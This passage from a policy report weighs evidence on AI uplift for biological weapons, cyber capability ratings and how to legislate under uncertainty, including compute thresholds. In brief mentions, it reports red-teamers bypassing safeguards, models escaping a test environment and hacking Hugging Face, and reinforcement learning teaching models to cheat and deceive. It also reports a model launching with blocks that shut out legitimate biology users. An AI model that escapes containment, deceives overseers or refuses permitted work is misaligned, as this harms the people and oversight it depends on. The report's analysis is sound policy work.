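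He gave no probability either, and "substantial risk" could mean 10% or 50%. He described Anthropic's findings only in very general terms and offered senators private briefings, so outsiders cannot check how far the 2023 models were from supplying every step.

Amodei left out the condition about safeguards when he spoke. In the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he goes straight from the missing pieces to "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, had already told the hearing that some witnesses expected severe biological dangers within two years, which also dropped the condition and shortened the original period of two to three years.

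### Early tests of attack planning

RAND and OpenAI each published a study of the question in January 2024. Both measured uplift, meaning how much better people do with an AI system than with existing tools, in this case the internet.

RAND had teams plan a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using one of two AI models. Experts then scored the plans. Teams with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was large enough to rule out chance. The models often refused to help, so the study partly measured their safeguards.

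OpenAI tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students on tasks related to creating a biological threat. The biologists who had AI used a research version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, biologists with AI scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with AI scored 0.25 points higher, but these differences could have been due to chance.

Both results fit Amodei's description of the models of 2023. They say little about his forecast, which concerned much stronger models.

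### Models against virologists

By 2025, models were beating specialists on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of practical questions about problems in laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on it, even on questions in their own specialities.

The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, found the same pattern on its own private questions. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models released up to October 2025 with people who have PhDs or similar experience. On open-ended biology questions, the experts scored 38% and the best models roughly 61%. On questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong, the experts scored 44% and the best models a little over 80%.

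These tests measured models working alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether people without biology training could get the same quality of help from the models. They gave 57 participants difficult written and computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants could use several AI models, and others could use only the internet.

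Zhang and colleagues describe the participants with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Other work has since repeated this figure, but it compares odds rather than accuracy. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little under 18%, which is about 3.5 times as high. That is still a large effect, though participants with AI got most of the problems wrong.

On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to them. AI didn't help on a long virology task for which participants received the most important paper in advance, so AI may help partly by finding the right source.

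The best models working alone often outscored the people using them. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the participants had not learned to get the most out of AI. If so, the same models could become more helpful as people gain experience with them.

### Safeguards without proof

Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their safeguards in 2025 without having shown that their models could help someone make a weapon. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of rules for preventing misuse and theft of the model. In Anthropic's trials, the model had noticeably helped novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon. But according to gentic.news, Anthropic was still uncertain whether the model had crossed the threshold that required the stricter rules.

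OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI chose to treat it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, though it said it did "not have definitive evidence" of this.

These decisions show only that the companies could no longer prove Amodei wrong, though people sometimes cite them as proof that he was right. As long as models did worse than experts on biology tests, a developer could cite the scores as evidence that the risk was low. That argument stopped working once models passed the tests, but a high score didn't show that a novice could make anything dangerous with a model's help.

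The decisions matter for the condition in Amodei's forecast, because developers put some of the safeguards in place before his two to three years were up. It is less clear how well they worked. The UK institute's testers got around the safeguards of every system they tried, but the time an expert needed to do this for biology rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

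Zhang and colleagues were more pessimistic. Nearly 90% of their participants with access to AI gave no indication of trouble with safeguards. That figure comes from what participants wrote about their work, so some may have had trouble without mentioning it. Many of the questions were also ordinary test questions that a model had little reason to refuse.

### A trial in the laboratory

The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to have the internet alone. The companies switched off their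 misuse filters for the trial, so it measured what the models could do without them.

Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. None of the tasks involved a dangerous virus. Participants received basic safety training but no instructions for the tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

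The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI did so, compared with five without it.

Active Site had arranged for specialists to forecast the result. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

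| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters expected AI to make a large difference, but the trial found no sign of one on its main measure. Virologists were the furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

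The trial could easily have missed a real effect, however. Hong and colleagues planned it on the assumption that 19% of people without AI and 40% of people with it would finish. Only nine people did, so chance plays a large part in the comparison. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, nine or ten of the 77 people with AI would have been expected to finish, and a trial with so few finishers had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Even if AI had tripled the odds, the trial would have missed the effect about one time in four.

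Some of the other results favoured AI. On the cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, against 55% without it, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

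The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect on novices, such as a tenfold increase in success, but its results are consistent with either no help or a moderate amount.

### Why written tests and laboratory trials disagree

Laboratory work depends partly on skills that are hard to put into words, such as keeping samples free of contamination or telling by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people who used AI found it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

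Test questions also come from experts, who know the right terms and include the relevant details. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not recognise a wrong answer. The AI models often made mistakes on the DNA task, and the group using them requested materials sooner than the other group but was no more likely to request the right ones. About 40% of the group with AI never showed it a picture of their work.

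A real attacker's work would be harder than the trial in some ways and easier in others. Active Site provided an equipped laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. Participants also worked on the tasks separately and never had to complete a whole project. But they had only about 156 hours and could not study at home, while an attacker might spend years on the work.

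The UK institute's findings may not contradict the trial's. The institute reports that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have an AI model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But it published no success rate for people without AI, some of whom might also have succeeded. Most of Active Site's AI group grew cells, for example, but so did most of the other group. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how much people used AI and whether they succeeded at that task.

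The institute's own comparison shows a large effect on written work. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds (interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a workable laboratory plan compared with people who had only the internet. Zhang and colleagues found a similar result. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital work than for physical work.

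The review also suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. In a 2026 Anthropic trial, 33 biologists with PhDs planned how to carry out dangerous biological work. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable.

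Amodei warned that more people would gain the technical means for an attack, and the first would probably be people who already have some of the skills. No comparable laboratory trial has tested people with this kind of training, which is a serious gap in the evidence.

The age of the models matters too. Active Site ran its trial almost exactly two years after the Senate hearing, at the start of the period Amodei had named. Companies released four new frontier models during the eight weeks of the trial alone, and Active Site published the results in February 2026. One of the trial's senior authors reports that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year (METR, 2026). The author recommends running such trials about every six months to check whether the quicker written tests are still a good guide.

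After learning the result, forecasters did not expect a repeat to turn out very differently. Their median prediction was that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in a 2026 trial, rising to 11% in 2030. But they had overestimated AI's effect the first time and may have overcorrected.

### The models of 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a month before the three-year period in Amodei's warning ended. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while only approved organisations can use Mythos. Anthropic judges such models against two thresholds. A model meets CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which would normally require expert researchers.

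Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It said the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and that "the unsafeguarded Mythos 5 can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic reached the same conclusions for Mythos 5.1 in September.

If the CB-1 rating is accurate, both of Amodei's main claims came true on time. But the rating is a precaution, like the decisions of 2025. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Mythos 5 to develop such weapons. The statement about well-resourced groups is more confident but supports a different worry. AI might help a government with an existing weapons programme work faster, but that would not increase the number of groups able to attempt an attack.

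The published evidence through July 2026 therefore supports a weaker version of the warning. AI could, at least in writing, supply much of the expert knowledge that Amodei said was keeping people safe. Nobody had shown publicly that AI could supply all of that knowledge, or that a novice could use it to build a working weapon.

Newer studies have not settled the matter. In November, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a trial in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a virus with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was already available. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and the trial was too small to give statistically significant results.

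Reflection asked whether releasing Beam would add to the existing risk, which is a sensible question for a developer. A legislator may instead need a comparison with people who have no AI at all, because only that would show the total increase in risk. If each new model is only slightly more helpful than the last, every developer can truthfully report a small increase while the total grows large.

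Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because people who want to do harm can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. The block also shut out a great many legitimate users. By August the company had cut the number of blocked requests by about 85%, though it still barred virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

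Safeguards like these work only while the developer controls the model. Anyone can download an open model and remove its protections. The UK institute reports that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in late 2025. If that gap has held, open models could match the June 2026 version of Mythos by early 2027. Amodei's condition about missing safeguards would then apply to them.

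### Why the absence of an attack proves little

No large biological attack using AI had become public by December 2026. This does not contradict Amodei's warning, because he predicted that more people would be able to attempt an attack, not that anyone would. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) treats risk as the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence, with threat depending on both capability and intent. If nobody with the capability wants to attack, there will be no attack, however much AI could help.

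Such events are also so rare that a few years without one are very weak evidence about the risk. In their first survey, Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how likely it was that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. The forecasters said they would raise this to 0.7% if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to complete the core tasks.

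| Yearly chance of such an outbreak | Chance of three years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | 99.1% |
| 0.7% | 97.9% |

Three years without an event are almost as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so someone who began by thinking the two rates equally probable would still give the higher one a 49.7% chance. The laboratory trial was more informative. After seeing its results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecasts, nine raised them, and the median forecast fell to 0.2%.

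Other specialists think the danger is much greater. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports on a 2026 survey in which 272 researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and similar capabilities at 12% by 2030. That is nearly 3% a year, about ten times the outbreak forecast. The survey covered every kind of weapon and counted any event that did $100 billion in damage, which explains some of the difference. The 12% estimate assumes that people take steps to reduce the risk. Without those steps, the researchers put the chance above 20%.

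### The comparison with cybersecurity

In his testimony, Amodei also briefly mentioned cybersecurity, where the evidence is much stronger. In early 2024, the best models completed just over 10% of the UK institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks. By late 2025, they completed half. In 2025, the institute also tested the first model to complete any of its expert-level tasks, which usually require more than ten years' experience.

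In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. By OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and building working attacks on them without human help. It can also do so by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only the goal. Before the release, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out capabilities at this level.

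OpenAI could move from "cannot rule out" to a definite statement because hacking is much easier to test. Evaluators can let the model attack a copy of a real system and see whether the attack works, without harming anyone. To test a biological weapon as directly, they would have to make one. They use harmless substitutes instead and have to judge how far the results apply to real weapons.

Unexpected behaviour is also easier to notice on a computer. In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophe from models acting against their developers' wishes from "very low" to "low". It cited several recently disclosed incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

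A "Critical" rating describes what a model can do, but the damage also depends on how well people defend themselves. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do, and Anthropic was already offering Mythos models for this purpose through Project Glasswing. A software company can often release a fix within days, whereas a new vaccine must go through trials and then reach millions of people.

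## Why are legislators asked to act before the uncertainty is resolved?

Bengio and colleagues point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that legislatures typically need years to draft, negotiate and implement a major law, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month. If a law takes two years and time horizons double every seven months, the first models it covers will be able to complete tasks about 11 times as long as models could when drafting began. At METR's newer rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the tasks will be about 100 times as long.

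### The argument for acting early

The agencies that enforce a law also need time to hire staff and learn how to test models. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award and later chaired the safety report, raised the problem at the same 2023 hearing as Amodei. In the *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he estimated that AI could match people on most mental tasks in anywhere from a few years to a couple of decades. He was most worried about it taking less than five years, because scientists, regulators and international organisations would probably need much longer to prepare.

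Clear evidence of a danger may also arrive too late. Amodei told the senators that it was hard to find everything harmful a model could do without releasing it widely, but a wide release exposes people to the harm.

Some of the harms would be permanent. A developer cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it, and a law passed after a pandemic cannot help the people who died in it. A legislature can repeal a bad law, although it often fails to. Bengio therefore wanted governments to act before a "Black swan", a rare event with enormous consequences.

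Companies are badly placed to solve the problem alone. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, and much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who are not the developer's customers.

Anyone who accepts all this has to make policy for models that don't exist yet. Amodei's advice was to "skate to where the puck is going", but a legislature that misjudges where AI is going can end up with a useless law. In what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", legislators who act early may entrench rules that don't work or do harm, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed.

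Several senators thought Congress had waited too long to act on social media. In the hearing record that Hendrix (2023) published as *Transcript*, the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said Congress had delayed and disregarded the dangers of social media and must not repeat that mistake. The comparison supports acting promptly once harms are visible more strongly than it supports acting before anyone has seen them.

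### What the witnesses and the employees asked for

Amodei made three requests at a hearing in 2023. He wanted the government to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the trained models on companies' servers. He wanted it to require new models to pass safety tests during training and before release, starting with tests for threats to national security such as biological weapons. He admitted that strict tests might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and that this might be necessary. Finally, he asked for money for the science of testing, arguing that regulation would be a rubber stamp without good measurements, and suggested that NIST, the US government's measurement agency, oversee the work.

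Bengio proposed going further, with licences for people and companies with access to highly capable systems, registration of models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, independent audits, and bans on systems with dangerous capabilities. He guessed that the right regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps a hundred times less likely, but he did not explain how he reached that figure.

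Willison (2026) counted 1,324 employees of AI developers among the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026. They included Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki. In the text, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that research.

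Some of the people asking legislators to act were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Dean Ball of OpenAI, for example, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent not to plan how to carry one out. Planning for a slowdown is a much smaller request than a licensing system, and a less certain forecast can justify it.

A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that experts said the companies wanted government help because none of them could credibly slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Each company does better by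 racing ahead whatever its rivals do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. A law that binds them all could change those incentives, at least within one country.

### When is a costly precaution worth it?

An invented example shows what a legislator would need to believe. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. Its expected benefit each year is

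chance of catastrophe × 0.1 × $10 trillion

and it breaks even when the yearly chance is

$1 billion / (0.1 × $10 trillion) = 0.001, or 0.1%.

The rule is worth ten times its cost if the chance is 1%, but only a tenth of its cost if the chance is 0.01%. The result depends just as much on the other numbers.

| Change to the example | Yearly chance at which the rule breaks even |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.1% |
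| The rule costs $10 billion | 1% |
| The rule cuts the chance by only a hundredth | 1% |
| The rule cuts the chance by half | 0.02% |
| The rule cuts the chance by 99%, as in Bengio's guess | 0.01% |
| The catastrophe costs $1 trillion | 1% |
| The catastrophe costs $100 trillion | 0.01% |
| The rule costs $10 billion and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by a hundredth | 100% |

In the last row, the rule would be worth its cost only if the catastrophe were otherwise certain to happen every year.

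For comparison, the forecasters who had seen the laboratory trial's results put the yearly chance of a major disease outbreak at 0.2%. At that probability, the original rule would break even only if the outbreak did $5 trillion in damage. Their forecast also included outbreaks unrelated to AI, which a rule for AI companies would not prevent.

Wide uncertainty does not by itself favour acting or waiting. Suppose a legislator thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. The average is 0.37%, so the rule's expected benefit is $3.7 billion, well above its $1 billion cost, even though the middle estimate only breaks even. But the cost may be just as uncertain. If it is equally likely to be $100 million, $1 billion or $10 billion, the average cost is also $3.7 billion, and the rule only breaks even.

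A rule might also increase the danger. If it has a 60% chance of cutting the danger by a tenth and a 40% chance of raising it by a tenth, the average cut is only 2%. The rule then breaks even at a yearly chance of 0.5%, five times the original figure.

Waiting helps if the legislator will learn something useful in the meantime. Suppose the yearly chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, and a year of research will show which. Passing the original rule now has an expected net benefit of $4.05 billion in that first year. If the chance turns out to be 0.01%, the rule loses $0.9 billion in each year it stays in force, so the expected loss from being unable to repeal it is half that, or $0.45 billion a year. Waiting is therefore better only if an unnecessary rule would stay in force for more than nine years after the research was finished. An expiry date within those nine years would make acting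 now the better choice. But if the two possible chances were 0.01% and 0.05%, the rule would not be worth its cost in either case, even with an expiry date.

### Could this reasoning justify almost anything?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject such calculations for AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they point out that an insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the cards. Nobody has a useful set of past cases or a precise model for an AI catastrophe, so the probabilities are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. Some people also count extinction as an almost unlimited loss because it would prevent all future lives, so even a tiny probability seems to justify any restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor add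 that a democratic state should not limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, challenges supporters of strong measures to say where they would stop, and whether they would ban open models, require approval for every release, or restrict where AI researchers can move. The US government once tried to limit encryption software because criminals might use it, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later governments rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

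Bengio acknowledged in 2023 that the most extreme risks were very uncertain, but leaned towards prudence because the harm could be so large. He quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who wrote that nobody would let a plane take off if experts disagreed this much about whether it would land safely. The comparison is imperfect because an airline can roughly estimate the cost of grounding a plane, while nobody knows what society would lose by holding back AI.

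A better reply is that legislators cannot avoid judging the probability. If they do nothing, they are assuming that the danger is small enough to accept. The worked example shows that this kind of reasoning can lead them to reject a rule, provided the losses are finite and someone has estimated the costs. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that huge stakes alone are not enough. Supporters can meet their demand for clear limits by writing rules that cover specific dangers and expire unless the legislature renews them.

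Waiting can also lead to harsher rules. A government that has prepared nothing is more likely to need an emergency order, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a more extraordinary intervention because it bypasses normal lawmaking. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, similarly fears that a public backlash could produce badly designed measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

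### Rules aimed at the wrong target

Early rules can also regulate the wrong thing. Narayanan and Kapoor object to laws that label whole fields, such as insurance, as "high-risk". Such a law might apply the same rules to software that reads scanned forms and software that decides whether to pay a claim. Bengio and colleagues point out that rules based on training compute miss the gains from run-time compute.

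In 2023, Suleyman predicted models trained with 1,000 times GPT-4's compute. If Congress had passed a law that year that applied only to such models, it would have covered no known model by September 2026, even though models had become far more capable by then.

Bengio proposed putting broad aims in the law and letting officials set and update the details. This works only if the officials understand the technology, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell told the same hearing that no government agency could match the developers' resources. The approach also gives officials more power, which is a problem if the industry gains influence over them.

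Some early targets turn out to be well chosen. Bengio's 2023 list included strict rules or bans for very advanced systems that might develop goals of their own, such as those trained with reinforcement learning, until there was clear evidence that they were safe. Anthropic has found that reinforcement learning can teach models to cheat and then to deceive people. But reinforcement learning has also produced many of the largest gains in AI since 2023, and a ban would have delayed much of the progress in mathematics and programming.

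### Large firms and commercial interests

Rules often cost small companies proportionally more. If compliance cost every developer a hypothetical $5 million a year, that would be about 0.01% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, which had reached $47 billion by May 2026, but a quarter of the revenue of a start-up that brings in $20 million a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about licences and bans on open models, which would leave fewer companies able to offer powerful AI. If thousands of products depend on the same model, attackers can exploit a single flaw in all of them, much as computer worms once spread through Microsoft Windows. Senator Josh Hawley raised a political concern about concentration at the 2023 hearing, saying the true nightmare would be a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI. He also questioned Amodei about Google's stake of at least 10% in Anthropic.

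Legislators can spare start-ups most of the cost by applying the heaviest duties only to the largest developers. Bengio proposed licences, and wanted many of the licensed organisations to be required to serve the public good. Neither idea settles what to do about open models, which small companies rely on and nobody can withdraw once they are released. Narayanan and Kapoor think this conflict is unavoidable because containing a superintelligence would require central control of AI, while protecting people from ordinary misuse requires spreading the technology and power over it more widely.

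The people who make the forecasts may profit from them. Amodei runs a company that sells AI, and warning that its products will soon be immensely powerful also helps advertise them. Mowshowitz notes that some critics dismissed the 2026 letter as a way to protect profits. A coordinated slowdown could help companies that are already ahead. A little under half of the early signatories worked at Anthropic, and by one count they made up only about 4% of the staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI operations.

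But Bengio and Russell, both university professors, gave similar warnings at the 2023 hearing, and the employees who signed the letter came from companies that compete fiercely. Some opponents of regulation have commercial interests too. Narayanan and Kapoor, who share many of the opponents' doubts, say that self-interested companies were among those who fought California's AI safety bill. Legislators have good reason not to take any company's figures on trust, and they can pay for independent tests.

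### Spending on defences instead

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather governments invested in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They recommend defending against biological attacks by screening synthetic DNA orders better, tracking dangerous materials, and paying trusted experts to look for gaps in these defences. They would defend against cyberattacks by helping schools, hospitals and power grids find and fix their weaknesses. These measures work whether or not an attacker uses AI. Restrictions on models may gain only a few months before open models catch up, and a breakthrough that made training cheap could defeat them.

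Most supporters of regulation would agree that such defences are valuable. In 2023, Bengio asked for heavy investment in countermeasures because he expected some people to ignore any rules. The dispute is over whether defences are enough. They take time to build, so even a few extra months can help. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders this head start if governments do it well.

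They also explain convincingly why governments neglect resilience. Resilience requires public money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a restriction puts most of the burden on AI companies and may need only an order from the president. A legislator who votes against new rules because defences are the better option still has to find the money for those defences.

### Measures worth taking under most forecasts

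Both sides support many of the same policies. Narayanan and Kapoor favour measures that would still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turned out to be wrong. These include transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers, also calls for more reporting by frontier developers.

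The Institute for Progress worked out a detailed version of this approach in August 2026, in response to the employees' letter. It found good evidence that companies were rapidly automating AI research, but less evidence about how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. It then looked for policies that met five conditions:

- They apply only to AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
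- They slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- They cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks prove unlikely.
- They do not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- They do not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

One of the institute's 23 recommendations is to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year and direct access to senior officials. In the earlier example, a 0.1% yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe is an expected loss of $10 billion a year. If CAISI's work reduced that chance by a hundredth, it would save an expected $100 million a year, more than the $84 million. Even if the chance were much smaller, the government would still have better advice on other questions about AI.

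The institute also proposed a conditional form of pacing, in which experts would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous. If a company reached that point, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips into safety research, defences or new uses of existing AI. People can agree on this response even if they disagree about whether it will ever be needed. But they would also have to agree on how to measure whether a company has reached that point, which METR's study of Anthropic shows is hard.

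An international agreement would need a way to check that each country was keeping its promises. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend research on ways to verify what AI chips are doing without revealing a company's secrets. By some optimistic estimates, barely 50 people work on this worldwide. They warn that without such technology, governments might have no reliable way to limit only the most dangerous work, and "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

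Some of the recommendations are harder to call low-regret. The institute wants tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend America's lead over China, and wants the two countries to write joint guidelines for managing the risks. Export controls harm trade and diplomacy whether or not automated research turns out to be dangerous.

Most of the other measures depend very little on the exact forecast. In August, the institute put the doubling time of time horizons at about seven months, while METR's update of November 2026 put it at 3.6 months. The case for better tests and more skilled officials is the same at either rate, but the faster rate gives the government much less time to put them in place.

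People who think the danger is close want more than preparation. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, thought the employees' letter was too soft. He wrote that officials would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed this much about whether it would collapse. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws called on companies to set up a pacing agreement among themselves at once. Better information and emergency plans would not have satisfied them, because a company could still train a dangerous model.

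## How do laws deal with not knowing what future systems can do?

Legislators who act early still have to specify which future models a law covers and what their developers must do. Nearly every text since 2023 identifies these models by training compute. Most also describe the harms they are meant to prevent and make some duties depend on what later tests and incidents reveal.

### Where the compute thresholds stand

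A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law's duties apply. The European Union's AI Act sets it at 10^25 FLOP. The official text of *Article 51*, published by the European Commission, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this has "high impact capabilities", which makes it a model with systemic risk. According to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), the developer of such a model must evaluate it, attack it to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft.

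American measures have mostly set the threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above that threshold to the government, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. California's legislature used 10^26 in a 2024 bill, SB 1047, and again in its successor, SB 53, which the California Assembly's analysis calls "much narrower than its predecessor". New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same threshold.

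| Text | Threshold (FLOP) | Further condition | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Enforceable for general-purpose models since August 2026 |
| US executive order (2023) | 10^26 | None | Revoked by President Trump in January 2025 |
| SB 1047 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | Yearly revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | In force since January 2026 |
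| RAISE Act | 10^26 | Same as SB 53 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The EU amended its AI Act in 2026, and the law will take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Britain has no comparable law and relies on its AI Security Institute, which tests models that developers agree to share.

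### Why legislators chose compute

A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, because it has to reserve the chips and the money. The law firm Pinsent Masons finds this reasoning in the Act's recitals, the paragraphs that explain the law's purpose. Nobody can measure what a model can do until it exists, so a law based on capability alone would leave a developer unsure of its duties until late in development. A high compute threshold also spares small companies from those duties.

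These advantages are real, but they depend on two predictions, that dangerous models will need at least the chosen amount of compute and that few harmless ones will use that much. Both predictions are now in doubt.

The European Commission says the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only "a handful of companies" were developing. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models above the threshold from 12 developers, including Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and could not rule out another 22. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models were about to cross it. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff that July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

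Many models will also pass the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP if compute keeps growing. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many notable models would do so under three scenarios.

| Scenario | By 2027 | By 2030 | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
| Median | about 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
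| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 | $1 trillion |

The median scenario assumed that training compute would grow 4.6-fold a year. The largest known run has barely grown since early 2025, so the true number at the end of 2026 may be closer to 10 than to 30, though outsiders can't check. The projection also counts all the models built from one training run as one, so a regulator that counted each version separately would have far more to supervise.

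### Capable models below the line

Better methods can also produce capable models that fall below a compute threshold. DeepSeek's V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying these numbers together and then by 6 gives an estimated training compute of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, rivalled OpenAI's o1 in early 2025.

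If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, a developer could have matched the original GPT-4 in September 2026 with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is below the EU's training-compute threshold, although GPT-4 is still above it.

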